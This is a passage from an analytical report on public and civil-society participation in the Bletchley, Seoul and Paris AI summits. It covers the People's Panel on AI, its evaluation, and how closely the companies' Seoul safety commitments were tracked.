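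*Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* quotes a speech in which Sunak placed losing control of AI completely among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". Officials could defend a special meeting on those grounds, since governments may need to prepare together even for an improbable danger. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) gives another reason, which is that no set of rules is likely to work unless technology executives support it. It also says that American companies' influence had helped to shift the debate towards catastrophic risk.

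Dividing the work between international bodies makes sense if the other bodies do their share. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, but in Britain the civil-society contributors to the Fringe considered existing regulation insufficient. The need for a small meeting also does not explain who got the places. The UK government list of attendees has 40 entries for industry, including Sony and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, neither of which was known for building frontier models. There were eventually about 150 participants, so officials could have found room for a trade union without making the meeting unmanageable.

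The summit's organisers held a series of consultations for people without a place at the summit, starting with four official events in October with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society. The series grew to 24 events, and the UK government reported that it had engaged with hundreds of people and organisations, as well as others who took part in online question-and-answer sessions. Tech Monitor reported that the partnerships were meant to ease fears that large technology companies would shape the agenda. But techUK was the industry's own trade body, and it advertised its event as a chance for members to tell the government directly what a good summit outcome would look like.

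People at these events raised many of the campaigners' concerns, including deepfakes, job losses and bias. Some warned that complicated regulation would favour large foreign companies over British start-ups. At a private roundtable, researchers in the humanities and social sciences told officials that concentrating on speculative long-term risks might undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) also records their warning that regulation should take account of possible monopolies in AI development.

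The government said these views had helped shape the discussions at Bletchley. But it had published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, more than a month before the first of the four official events. Officials also cautioned that their summary might include views expressed by only one participant, so readers cannot tell which views were common. In Arnstein's terms this was consultation, and it came too late to affect the choice of subject.

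### The open letter and the communiqué

Campaigners published their open letter to Sunak on 30 October. Connected by Data and the digital-rights campaigners Open Rights Group co-ordinated it with the TUC, the British trade union federation, which then represented 5.5 million workers. The signatories included academics and members of the House of Lords as well as organisations, though reports often mention only "more than 100 organisations". The organisations included American, European and international trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla.

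The signatories called the summit "a missed opportunity", saying it had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affected most. They gave examples of harm already happening, such as people being fired by algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules for those systems. Their main demand was that people exposed to harm from AI should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterwards. They did not propose a particular law.

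Some of the people who did have seats at the summit published their own statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2023). Despite its title, they released it on 1 November, the first day of the two-day summit. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributes the statement to 11 organisations, but it has 12 signatories, of which seven are organisations and five are individuals. The organisations included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

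They were much more specific about regulation. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's life, make somebody legally liable when things went wrong, and give regulators the power to impose sanctions. They also wanted governments to examine AI systems where people use them as well as in laboratories, and to ask whether a task needs AI at all. They said any research meant to guide policy should be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms on which outsiders get access to data.

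The letter's signatories dismissed the frontier agenda as "speculation" about remote risks. The communiqué's signatories, which included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an organisation that itself works on extreme risks, were more diplomatic. They argued that societies would be unprepared for future problems unless they built the institutions to handle current ones. Both groups believed that dealing with current harm would help governments manage future dangers, so they disagreed less in practice than their difference in tone suggested.

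They also differed in whom they could claim to represent. The unions behind the letter had millions of members. The people at Bletchley admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not represent everyone affected. They regretted the shortage of voices from outside rich countries, although they were based in Britain and the United States. The groups overlapped. The AI Now Institute signed both statements, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, supported the People's AI Summit on 30 October and signed the communiqué two days later.

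### What governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. The table compares the critics' demands with the text of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Demand | Made by | Corresponding part of the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise harm from existing AI | All the critics | "Significant risks" in daily life, including housing, employment and justice; a need to address human rights, bias and privacy |
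| Act on that harm | All the critics | A welcome for efforts in other international bodies; the declaration's own agenda for action covers frontier risk only |
| Give affected communities an equal seat | Open letter | A general role for civil society beside governments, companies and academics |
| Pass binding laws with liability and sanctions | Communiqué | "Regulation" and "accountability" in a list of matters to address; encouragement to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach |
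| Make testing independent of companies | Communiqué | A strong responsibility on developers to ensure safety, including through testing; a promise to develop governments' own capability |
| Break up monopolies | People's AI Summit | Nothing |

The critics' main success was getting their concerns acknowledged. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* notes that the summit, though about safety, ended up mentioning almost every issue that AI might affect, and expresses hope that this was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too narrow. But governments committed to act only on frontier risk. They called the other problems critically important but left them to existing bodies, as British officials had proposed before the summit.

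That makes it hard to credit the campaigners with the broader wording. Officials had already acknowledged misinformation, bias and automation in their published guidance, and human rights and fairness had appeared in earlier international principles. The letter also came out only two days before 28 countries announced an agreed text, which left very little time for redrafting. Lobbying over the summer could have had more effect, and dated drafts or a negotiator's account would help to show whether it did.

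The evidence is slightly better for the critics who attended the summit. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as frontier risks. Several participants also suggested that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, a view the communiqué's signatories certainly held. Because the summary does not name anyone, the suggestion could equally have come from the Future of Life Institute, which attended and also favoured binding law, or from a government.

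Some governments and leading companies agreed on 2 November that the next generation of models should be independently evaluated, partly by new state bodies such as Britain's AI Safety Institute. This gave some of the testing to bodies outside the companies, as the communiqué's signatories wanted, but the agreement was voluntary and applied only to frontier models. British officials said that the institute would also look at social harms such as bias. The civil-society contributors to the Fringe wrote afterwards that the institute's focus on advanced systems was too narrow and ignored software that was already giving the public advice on pensions and tax.

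The campaigners at the People's AI Summit lost the argument over a global network. Governments agreed to support international research on frontier safety and a "State of the Science" report. But they appointed the academic Yoshua Bengio to lead the report, and other academics helped write it, so companies were not simply assessing themselves.

### What the organisers claimed

The letter's organisers claimed more than this record supports. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* says the letter challenged the summit's narrative, strengthened the position of civil-society groups at Bletchley and forced politicians to address the role of workers. It also reports more than 50 media appearances within a week.

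*AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), the campaign's own list of its coverage, has 49 entries, including the BBC's evening television news, the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg. The coverage was a little less varied than the list suggests, because three entries are the same agency story on different websites and a CNBC article appears twice. About 4,600 people visited the letter's website. None of this shows that any politician changed a decision, and unions still had no place at the summit.

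The Fringe's organisers were more careful, calling it "encouraging" that the government's later response to its consultation on AI regulation reflected some of the issues they had raised, such as bias, privacy and skills. These were also common topics at the official roundtables, so the Fringe was only one of several possible causes. Coldicutt reported the attendance and energy at her forum and invited people to help plan further meetings.

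Ministers had an interest in praising the forums too. Donelan, in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, called such events "absolutely crucial" for making sure that people heard the voices of broader society. The government later claimed in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that an "inclusive public dialogue" had let a range of voices shape its key decisions, but it did not identify a decision that had changed as a result. Critics of the UN conferences had warned that governments might use a lively forum nearby as proof of openness, and Donelan came close to doing so in her speech.

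Independent journalists reported the dispute over participation. Scientific American interviewed signatories of the communiqué about the companies' outsized role and the danger of regulatory capture. But its evidence for the companies' influence was modest. One example was the official use of the word "frontier", which campaigners had also used.

### Later judgements of the summit

Early verdicts on the summit depended partly on what people had hoped it would do. Cuéllar (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, which had attended, called it "a major diplomatic breakthrough" but accepted that it had left many policy problems unsolved. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), released afterwards, four British academies called for action on both the immediate effects of AI and the longer-term concerns about existential risk.

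Bletchley's reputation improved as other summits followed. RUSI, a defence think tank, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the 2025 meeting had replaced the caution of earlier ones with "boosterism". Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, described Bletchley as a serious effort at governance and thought the series had since become more of a showcase for people selling AI. The institutions have also lasted. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* counts the international network of AI evaluation bodies, which grew out of institutes like Britain's, among the most tangible results of the summits.

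These are good reasons to think the narrow agenda helped Bletchley produce something durable. They don't answer the complaint about who was there, although later events made Bletchley's record on inclusion look better. Chinasa Okolo had signed the 2023 communiqué criticising the organisers for inviting only a small part of civil society. By April 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) was reporting criticism that the New Delhi summit had physically excluded civil society.

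## The People's Panel on AI and its independent evaluation

The 11 members of the People's Panel on AI were chosen by lottery, whereas most speakers at the London forums in the week of the Bletchley summit represented an organisation or worked on AI. The panel was a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by stratified lottery, or sortition, to learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. An outside evaluator, Anna Beckett, studied the panel as it took place.

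### An Oregon model for an AI summit

Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* traces the idea for the panel to a podcast episode about the Citizens' Initiative Review in Oregon. One of the organisers heard the episode and then circulated a rough note proposing that citizens review the coming summit and the AI Fringe.

Oregon's voters can decide directly on proposed laws, but many know little about the measures on their ballots. The state tried out the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2010 and made it permanent the next year. A panel of 20 to 24 voters, chosen to resemble the electorate, spends four or five days on a single measure and hears from advocates and background witnesses. It then writes a "Citizens' Statement", which, according to Participedia, sets out the key facts that a majority accepts, how many panellists support or oppose the measure, and their reasons. The state prints the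 statement in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

Connected by Data kept the Oregon model's lottery, few days of hearings and public statement. But an Oregon panel judges one measure before a public vote, and voters receive its opinion in the pamphlet. The London panel had to give a verdict on AI in general and make recommendations to government, industry, academics and civil society, none of which had to reply.

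Connected by Data (2024) reports that the People's Panel took six weeks from design to delivery. Henrietta Hopkins, whose firm Hopkins Van Mil ran the deliberation, had worried that this was too short to do the method justice. Afterwards she said she had kept to her principles, and began trying out "lightning deliberation" in other work. The Mozilla Foundation, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery funded the panel.

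The members first met on Zoom for two hours, the week before the summit. They then spent four days in London:

- On Tuesday 31 October they had a half-day session, and raised questions about trust, privacy and the data that companies use to train models.
- On Wednesday they went to plenary talks at the Fringe, tried out generative AI tools and talked one to one with scientists at a "Hopes and Fears Lab" run by the Kavli Centre.
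- On Thursday they heard a session on the future of work and, as Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes, watched recordings of the Bletchley working groups reporting their conclusions.
- On Friday they worked on their recommendations all morning and presented them at 13:30.

The panel watched the Bletchley summit only on screen and delivered its verdict the day after it ended. The verdict could not have influenced the declaration, which governments had already published on the Wednesday.

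### Choosing 12 people

The Sortition Foundation, which organises such lotteries, sent 4,123 invitations to people on an opt-in list, and 490 (about 12 per cent) expressed interest. The foundation selected 12, of whom 11 took part. Jeni Tennison, the founder of Connected by Data, and Tim Davies, who was its research director, write in *Let's give people power over AI* that the foundation drew the members at random to reflect the country's diversity in age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, type of area and local level of deprivation. They mention retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners among the members.

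Stratifying the lottery corrects for some of the bias in who replies. If far more men than women had volunteered, the foundation could still have drawn equal numbers of each. Stratifying can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, and the criteria that Tennison and Davies list do not include education or political views. Everyone on the panel had also joined a list, answered an invitation and been free to spend four days in London, so people who avoid public meetings, or who could not leave a job or a relative for that long, were probably scarce.

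The other difficulty is size. Even if each of the seven criteria had only two categories, there would be 128 possible combinations, and 11 people can cover at most 11 of them. England has nine regions, so a panel with someone from each has only two places left. If one person in ten holds a particular view about AI, a simple random sample of 11 people has a 31 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. The chance falls to 8 per cent with 24 people, the upper size of an Oregon panel, and to almost nothing with 120. About 120 people took part in the People's Panel on Digital ID, a British panel chosen by lottery. *Beyond Digital ID* (Purser, 2026) described that panel when it was close to making its recommendations.

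How much this matters depends on what the organisers claim. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who was on the panel's advisory group, argued that large surveys capture attitudes across the population, while deliberation is better for complicated questions that involve trade-offs. Eleven people are enough to show that people without technical training can learn about AI and ask good questions, but too few to establish what the British public would want if it had the same four days to think.

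### The recommendations

Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published seven recommendations:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south taking part in co-operation on regulation.
2. A British system of governance with citizens at its heart. Scientists, ethicists, companies and civil society would supply evidence, and government and citizens would then work on decisions together.
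3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI at home, at school, at work and in the community, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training so that nobody is left behind. Employers could pay into a tax fund for this.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, which would include keeping the panel going.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
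7. Transparency at all times from everyone involved. For example, AI models could have something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would protect intellectual property but which developers would share when things went wrong.

The fourth and seventh recommendations contain ideas that an official could cost or draft. The sixth is so general that hardly anyone could oppose it or tell whether it had been carried out. The published list also omits how many members supported each recommendation, whereas an Oregon panel has to state how many of its members support the measure it is reviewing.

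The members went further in their discussions. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) summarises Hopkins Van Mil's fuller report, which includes "red lines", the term that had disappeared from the EU expert group's guidelines in 2019. The panel did not want AI to increase inequality, abuse personal data or replace judges and jurors. It also opposed replacing human contact where such contact was best for society.

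In their review of the week, the members said they were glad to have heard about jobs, education and elections, and glad that the Bletchley Declaration had acknowledged the importance of AI safety. They wanted more on climate change, the power of technologists, current harms (particularly through social media), and practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Ministers and campaigners had spent months disputing whether present harms or extreme risks should come first, and the panel asked for more on both. The panel also did not simply adopt the outlook of the Fringe's corporate partners.

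The panel's enthusiasm for public participation is weak evidence that the public would rank it near the top of its priorities without being asked about it. The first, second and fifth recommendations all ask for citizens to have a continuing role, which Connected by Data also campaigns for. But the organisers had asked the members to imagine how people might be involved in future decisions about AI, so some recommendation of this kind was almost certain. The members may well have meant it, since people who have just found that they can follow a debate have good reason to want another one.

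### Beckett's evaluation

The Ada Lovelace Institute funded Beckett's evaluation, which used a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how an activity is supposed to produce its results. For a panel like this one to have an effect, its members have to learn enough to form a judgement, deliberate fairly and produce something useful. People with power then have to hear it, believe it and act on it. Beckett examined learning, fairness, credibility and quality through two waves of surveys, observation and interviews. Connected by Data drew on her evaluation and Hopkins Van Mil's report for a policy briefing, which concluded that the panel had demonstrated the "feasibility, utility and value" of the method.

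There is a strong case that such a panel is feasible. Eleven people with varied jobs and backgrounds completed the programme and agreed on a list, even though the schedule had worried an experienced facilitator.

There is also some evidence that panel members learned. Tennison and Davies write that fear was the predominant emotion at the start. When members tried ChatGPT, it could not answer questions about that day's weather because its training data stopped at an earlier date. This helped them see it as a tool with limits, and they became more hopeful about what AI could do. This account of learning is plausible, but feeling more hopeful is different from understanding more, and a few days of sympathetic attention from experts might cheer people up whatever they were taught.

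On fairness, Hopkins said that the intensity of the week had built trust and that the members did not all have to agree. The members had a more mixed reception outside the group. Janet, one of the members, recalled a session in which someone suggested that ordinary citizens could not understand AI. She replied that they could still ask what value the technology had and whether society wanted it.

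The people who came to hear the panel found it credible. Staff from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded to the presentation. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, called it the most important event of the week for him. He thought some of the points were already part of the debate and that the need to involve people was the crucial one. Another audience member particularly liked the recommendation on work because it was specific about training and taxes. These responses are encouraging, but the people who gave them had chosen to attend, and praising a panel doesn't commit a company to anything. A better test is whether techUK's member companies would pay into the training fund.

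The claims about utility and value depend on later events, which Beckett could not study. The panel finished on 3 November, and on 17 November Davies expected the evaluation to be finished the following week. By then, no government could have adopted a recommendation and shown that the panel was the reason. Few stakeholders answered the survey, either. Connected by Data had advertised an anonymous evaluation survey in its bulletin, whose readers had signed up for news of the panel, so even many responses would have provided little evidence about officials who had never heard of it.

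The evaluation's independence is also open to question. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for it, and Reeve, the institute's associate director, sat on the panel's advisory group. The institute therefore had some interest in the panel's success, even if it never interfered with the evaluator. Beckett also later worked with the organiser, Connected by Data, whose *Public Voices in AI* describes her as "our associate" on a successor panel that began in 2024. This later work doesn't show that she was biased in November 2023, but it makes her evaluation less useful for persuading a sceptic.

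Oregon's evaluators had more distance from the people running the reviews, though they were not completely separate. The National Science Foundation and a University of Washington research fund supported Gastil and Knobloch's *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* on the 2010 trial, and both researchers worked at the university. But in *Building a More Informed Electorate*, a later study covering five years, Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015) thanked the state's review commission and Healthy Democracy, a group that raised money to sustain the reviews, for comments on the study's design and analysis.

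### What became of the panel

The recommendation to retain the panel was partly fulfilled, mainly by its organiser. Most members agreed to stay involved and met monthly on Zoom. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) explains that this was unplanned and that the organisation had committed staff time only until the end of March 2024 and was looking for sponsors.

Meanwhile, members took their recommendations to other audiences. Janet and another member, Sharif, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023. Three members spoke to more than 40 people from 11 businesses in finance, healthcare and utilities. Janet also addressed a conference in Truro on AI in education. The AI Fringe's closing paper included a chapter on the panel.

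In June 2024 Connected by Data set up a six-member advisory panel for Public Voices in AI, a £1 million research project led by the University of Sheffield. It recruited people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI, apparently including three from the first panel. The new panel advised researchers on survey questions and on communities the research had missed. In November 2024 it also gave officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology its views on early designs for a "Digital Centre of Government". This panel got closer to government than the first had, though the subject was public services rather than the rules for AI companies.

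The third recommendation, on awareness, can be traced most clearly in later work. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* credits the panel's advice for a decision to present research findings as a webtoon, a comic read by scrolling down a phone. Margaret Colling, a retired librarian from Morecambe who had been on the 2023 panel, then argued for using webtoons to teach people about AI. The result was Let's Talk AI, a campaign that appeared on bus stops and social media in April 2026. According to the university, Colling suggested bus stops because people wait there during an ordinary day and do not go to conferences or webinars.

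In Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, Susan Oman, who led the campaign, says there is a "clear line of impact" back to the first panel. She has an interest in saying so, but the connection is unusually easy to trace because the same person was involved in both the panel and the campaign, and the step in between is on record. University of Sheffield's *Let's Talk AI launches* lists several inspirations, including Oman's own research and gaps in existing provision, so she might have run some awareness campaign even without the panel, though it would probably have looked different without Colling.

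It was also only a pilot in three places, paid for by a research council. Colling and Oman were still asking the government to back a national version. After the government announced a skills programme that concentrated on the economy, Connected by Data had organised an open letter with more than 70 signatories asking ministers to teach all citizens about AI. A minister replied, but in early 2026 the government launched its AI Skills Hub without involving community groups. More than 100 people or organisations signed a second letter, which had received no answer by the time of the annual report.

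The annual report's account of the panel's "ripples" mentions no progress towards an employer-funded training pot or flight recorders for AI models. The panel had also called for a global body in 2023, and Connected by Data was still making that request when it helped to start a campaign for a Citizens' Track in international AI governance.

Another Connected by Data project had a particular document to influence and a government department that wanted help with it, both of which the panel lacked. In autumn 2025 more than 1,000 students in 23 settings discussed generative AI in education, using materials that Connected by Data had designed for their teachers. The Department for Education, which was updating its safety standards for AI products at the time, paid part of the cost. Fay Skevington, an official there, said the students' views "directly informed" the new standards, which the department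 published in January 2026. Her statement is much stronger evidence of influence than applause at a presentation, because it comes from the department that wrote the standards. The annual report similarly concluded that deliberation works best on a specific issue or tool.

In September 2025, the minutes of Connected by Data's *Governance Board* (Macaulay, 2025) recorded that public involvement had been a difficult message to campaign on, because the organisation still had to convince people of the case for public engagement in general. The board nevertheless saw the 2023 panel as the start of the organisation's most successful line of work. It also discussed whether the organisation should continue beyond March 2027, the end of the five years its founders had originally set.

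### Whom a mini-public can speak for

A forum of organisations and a mini-public have different grounds for asking officials to listen. The TUC could tell ministers that it spoke for millions of union members, who had joined and could leave. A digital-rights charity may have no members, but it can offer legal knowledge or years of casework. Nobody elected or appointed the 11 people on the panel to represent anyone, and they answered to no organisation. Their grounds were that they resembled the wider public and had been given time to learn. They could report what a varied group had concluded after four days, and suggest that others might conclude something similar.

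Oregon law (*ORS 250.141*) requires a notice beside each panel's statement explaining that the opinions are those of the panel's members and "NOT official opinions" of the state. The London members compared themselves to a jury, which society already trusts with serious decisions. The comparison is fair as far as ability goes, but a jury answers a narrow question after hearing both sides. Its authority also comes from the law, whereas nobody had given the London panel authority to decide anything.

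The lottery addresses a common objection to civil-society forums, that they attract people with strong opinions and a professional reason to be there. Panel members had no grants to renew or policies to defend. However, the organisers of a mini-public choose the question, the witnesses and the timetable. Members who have only just met are badly placed to object, unlike an established union, which arrives with its own agenda.

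Organisations can also keep up the pressure after the meeting. Tennison and Davies argue that unions, patient groups and community associations are needed to demand a say when the people introducing an AI system won't listen. A panel cannot call a strike or bring a court case. Its members went back to their jobs, and those who continued did so with an organisation's help. This suggests using the two together, with a mini-public showing what people think once they are informed and organisations pressing for a response. Neither can replace the other, because a government that consults 11 citizens has still not consulted the unions, and a summit that invites 40 charities may include nobody from outside the field.

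### What a stronger evaluation would have measured

Of the 490 people who volunteered for the panel, 478 were not selected. An evaluator could have asked a matched group of them the same questions about AI before and after the summit, when AI was widely covered in the news. If this group had become as hopeful or well informed as the panel, the deliberation would deserve less credit. With only 11 panellists, the comparison would detect only large differences, but it would still be better than none. A further survey a year later would show whether the learning had lasted.

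The organisers would need to run several panels on the same question to find out whether the recommendations reflected informed public opinion or the particular people and witnesses in the room. Proposals that recurred across panels would deserve more weight. One panel could work without any prompt about public participation, to see whether members raised it themselves. Each panel could also record how many members supported each proposal and why the others did not.

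Measuring influence would have to start before the first meeting, with a list of decisions that were still open, such as the work programme of the new AI Safety Institute or the agenda for the next summit. The evaluator could then use process tracing on each decision and interview some officials who had not attended the presentation. Oregon's evaluators studied the panels and also surveyed voters at large, and *The Citizens’ Initiative Review* reports that most voters became aware of the statements and that many read them. Only 9 per cent of the people they tried to reach in 2010 responded, and 4 per cent in 2012, so those results need caution too. An evaluator in London would have had far fewer people to cover, since a few dozen civil servants were responsible for most of the decisions the panel hoped to affect.

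## The Seoul and Paris summits of 2024 and 2025

The campaigners' open letter came out only two days before the Bletchley summit opened, and the People's Panel gave its recommendations the day after it closed. The French presidency backed a public consultation that began five months before the Paris summit of February 2025. At a smaller summit in Seoul, held between the two, companies made written promises that outsiders could check.

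### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. Nine of the developers were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. In its framework, the company had to:

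- set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, with examples and an explanation of how it chose them;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it would do if a model crossed one, up to not developing or deploying the model at all.

The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public helped to assess the risks, so a company that consulted none of them could keep the promise by saying so.

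On the second day of the Seoul summit, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.

Critics had a recent reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to allow testing of their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, British officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio thought regulation would have to follow. Civil-society groups liked the emphasis on safety research and scientific co-operation, but according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* they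 worried about who dominated the field of AI safety.

### Checking the promises

The commitments did not assign anyone to check compliance. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog non-profit, did so and announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline.

The tracker assessed whether each company had published everything it had promised and also gave each a letter grade. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists six companies as having fully met their commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus, so even companies that had fully met their commitments scored no higher than that. Six companies got an F. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, though it gave many of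 them credit for covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

Anyone can check the simplest part of this against *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models. In March 2025, the list showed that ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. Six companies therefore lacked a proper framework, the same number that fell short in the tracker. The Midas Project named Meta and xAI among the companies that had not delivered every component. Both had published something, so they were probably two of the four partial cases.

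Full compliance is harder to distinguish from partial compliance, because the judgment depends on how much hedging a grader allows. Meta limited its security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that it might not adopt some of its safeguards unless other companies had similar ones. A strict grader could object that the companies had made no such exceptions in Seoul, while a lenient one could point out that the Seoul text allowed their approaches to evolve, as long as they explained the changes publicly.

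A later assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It explained its scores more fully, with a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a drastic step such as a pause, without saying who would decide. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

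Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 per cent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies were well below what their own competitors had shown to be possible, which may be a fairer comparison for a young industry than the standards of nuclear power. Like most of the tracker, this assessment covers what companies wrote, which may not match how careful they are in practice.

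There is little sign that the bad grades led any company to publish a framework. According to MLex (2025), four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined the commitments just before the Paris summit. Of the twenty signatories, twelve had a framework on METR's list in March 2025. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight without one, including all three Chinese signatories. The tracker recorded conduct accurately enough, but a company willing to accept a public F faced no further penalty.

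Other groups have kept grading the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers current harms as well as existential safety, and Anthropic again earned the highest overall grade. By contrast, the organisers of the Paris summit left any follow-up with the companies out of the programme, even though the summit was the deadline for the frameworks, as RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* points out.

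### The consultation before Paris

Five organisations ran the consultation in partnership with the French presidency. Three were French public or academic bodies: the French Digital Council, the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, and a technology policy centre at Sciences Po. The others were Make.org, which runs online consultations, and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. All five hoped to increase the summit's "inclusivity, legitimacy, and impact", according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, which also lists the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent among the supporters of the citizens' part of the consultation.

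From 16 September to 4 November 2024, anyone could go online and propose ways of making AI benefit the public. They could also vote for or against other people's proposals, or stay neutral. The consultation drew 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes. The organisers accepted 502 of the proposals. Their report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), classed a proposal as popular if more than 63 per cent of its votes were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 55 per cent were in favour and more than 20 per cent against. Analysts then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular and 9 controversial ideas.

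Many of the popular ideas were about restraint. The largest group of these, with 34 proposals, was for having people monitor the spread of AI and keep it under human control. Another 27 proposals were for limiting AI to particular uses, and 20 were for common ethical rules and global governance. The largest group overall, with 56 proposals, was for using AI to simplify dealings with government offices, but voters were divided on it.

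The Future Society ran the experts' part of the consultation. *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports that the group heard from more than 200 people in universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The organisers combined the results of both parts into five priorities: global governance, shared safety standards, education and work, the environment, and AI in the public interest. They presented these on 9 December 2024, two months before the Paris summit.

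Make.org's president, Axel Dauchez, called the exercise a "world premiere" that gave a first glimpse of what citizens thought about AI. Participants volunteered, so people with strong views or an interest in technology were probably over-represented. The 11 members of the People's Panel, by contrast, were chosen by lottery. The organisers described contributions from around the globe, but their report compared participating citizens with French population figures, which suggests that they expected most of them to be French.

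The consultation did avoid the worst fault of the official events before Bletchley, which was that they began after the British government had fixed the summit's objectives. A few organisations had a better channel. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil-society organisations that met for seven months before the summit. The group must have started well before the citizens' votes were in, and its civil-society members could hear objections and answer them, which people voting on a website cannot do.

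### What reached the summit statement

The organisers made two specific requests under each of their five priorities. The table compares all ten requests with the summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

| Request from the consultation | Closest part of the statement | Where the match may have come from |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI risks | Renewed commitment to a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Earlier UN agreement |
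| New ways to include civil society and poorer countries | Recognition that inclusive dialogue is needed, with no new mechanism | Familiar from earlier international texts |
| Report card on companies' commitments | A note that companies had made voluntary commitments | No real match |
| Clear thresholds for oversight | Nothing | No match |
| Global initiative on AI education and critical thinking | Education and training as subjects for research on jobs | Weak match |
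| International task force on disruption at work | Network of observatories on AI and jobs | Possibly the consultation, but work was already a theme of the summit |
| Public ranking of models by environmental impact | Observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency | Possibly the consultation |
| Mandatory efficiency standards that auditors can check | Nothing mandatory | No match |
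| "AI Commons" initiative for the public interest | Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator | Existing French proposal |
| Global charter for public-interest AI | No charter in the text | No match |

The two closest matches had earlier origins. UN members had already agreed on the scientific panel in their Global Digital Compact, and the Paris text only "reaffirmed" it. The French government's AI Commission had proposed an international fund for public-interest AI before the summit, as the consultation's own report mentions.

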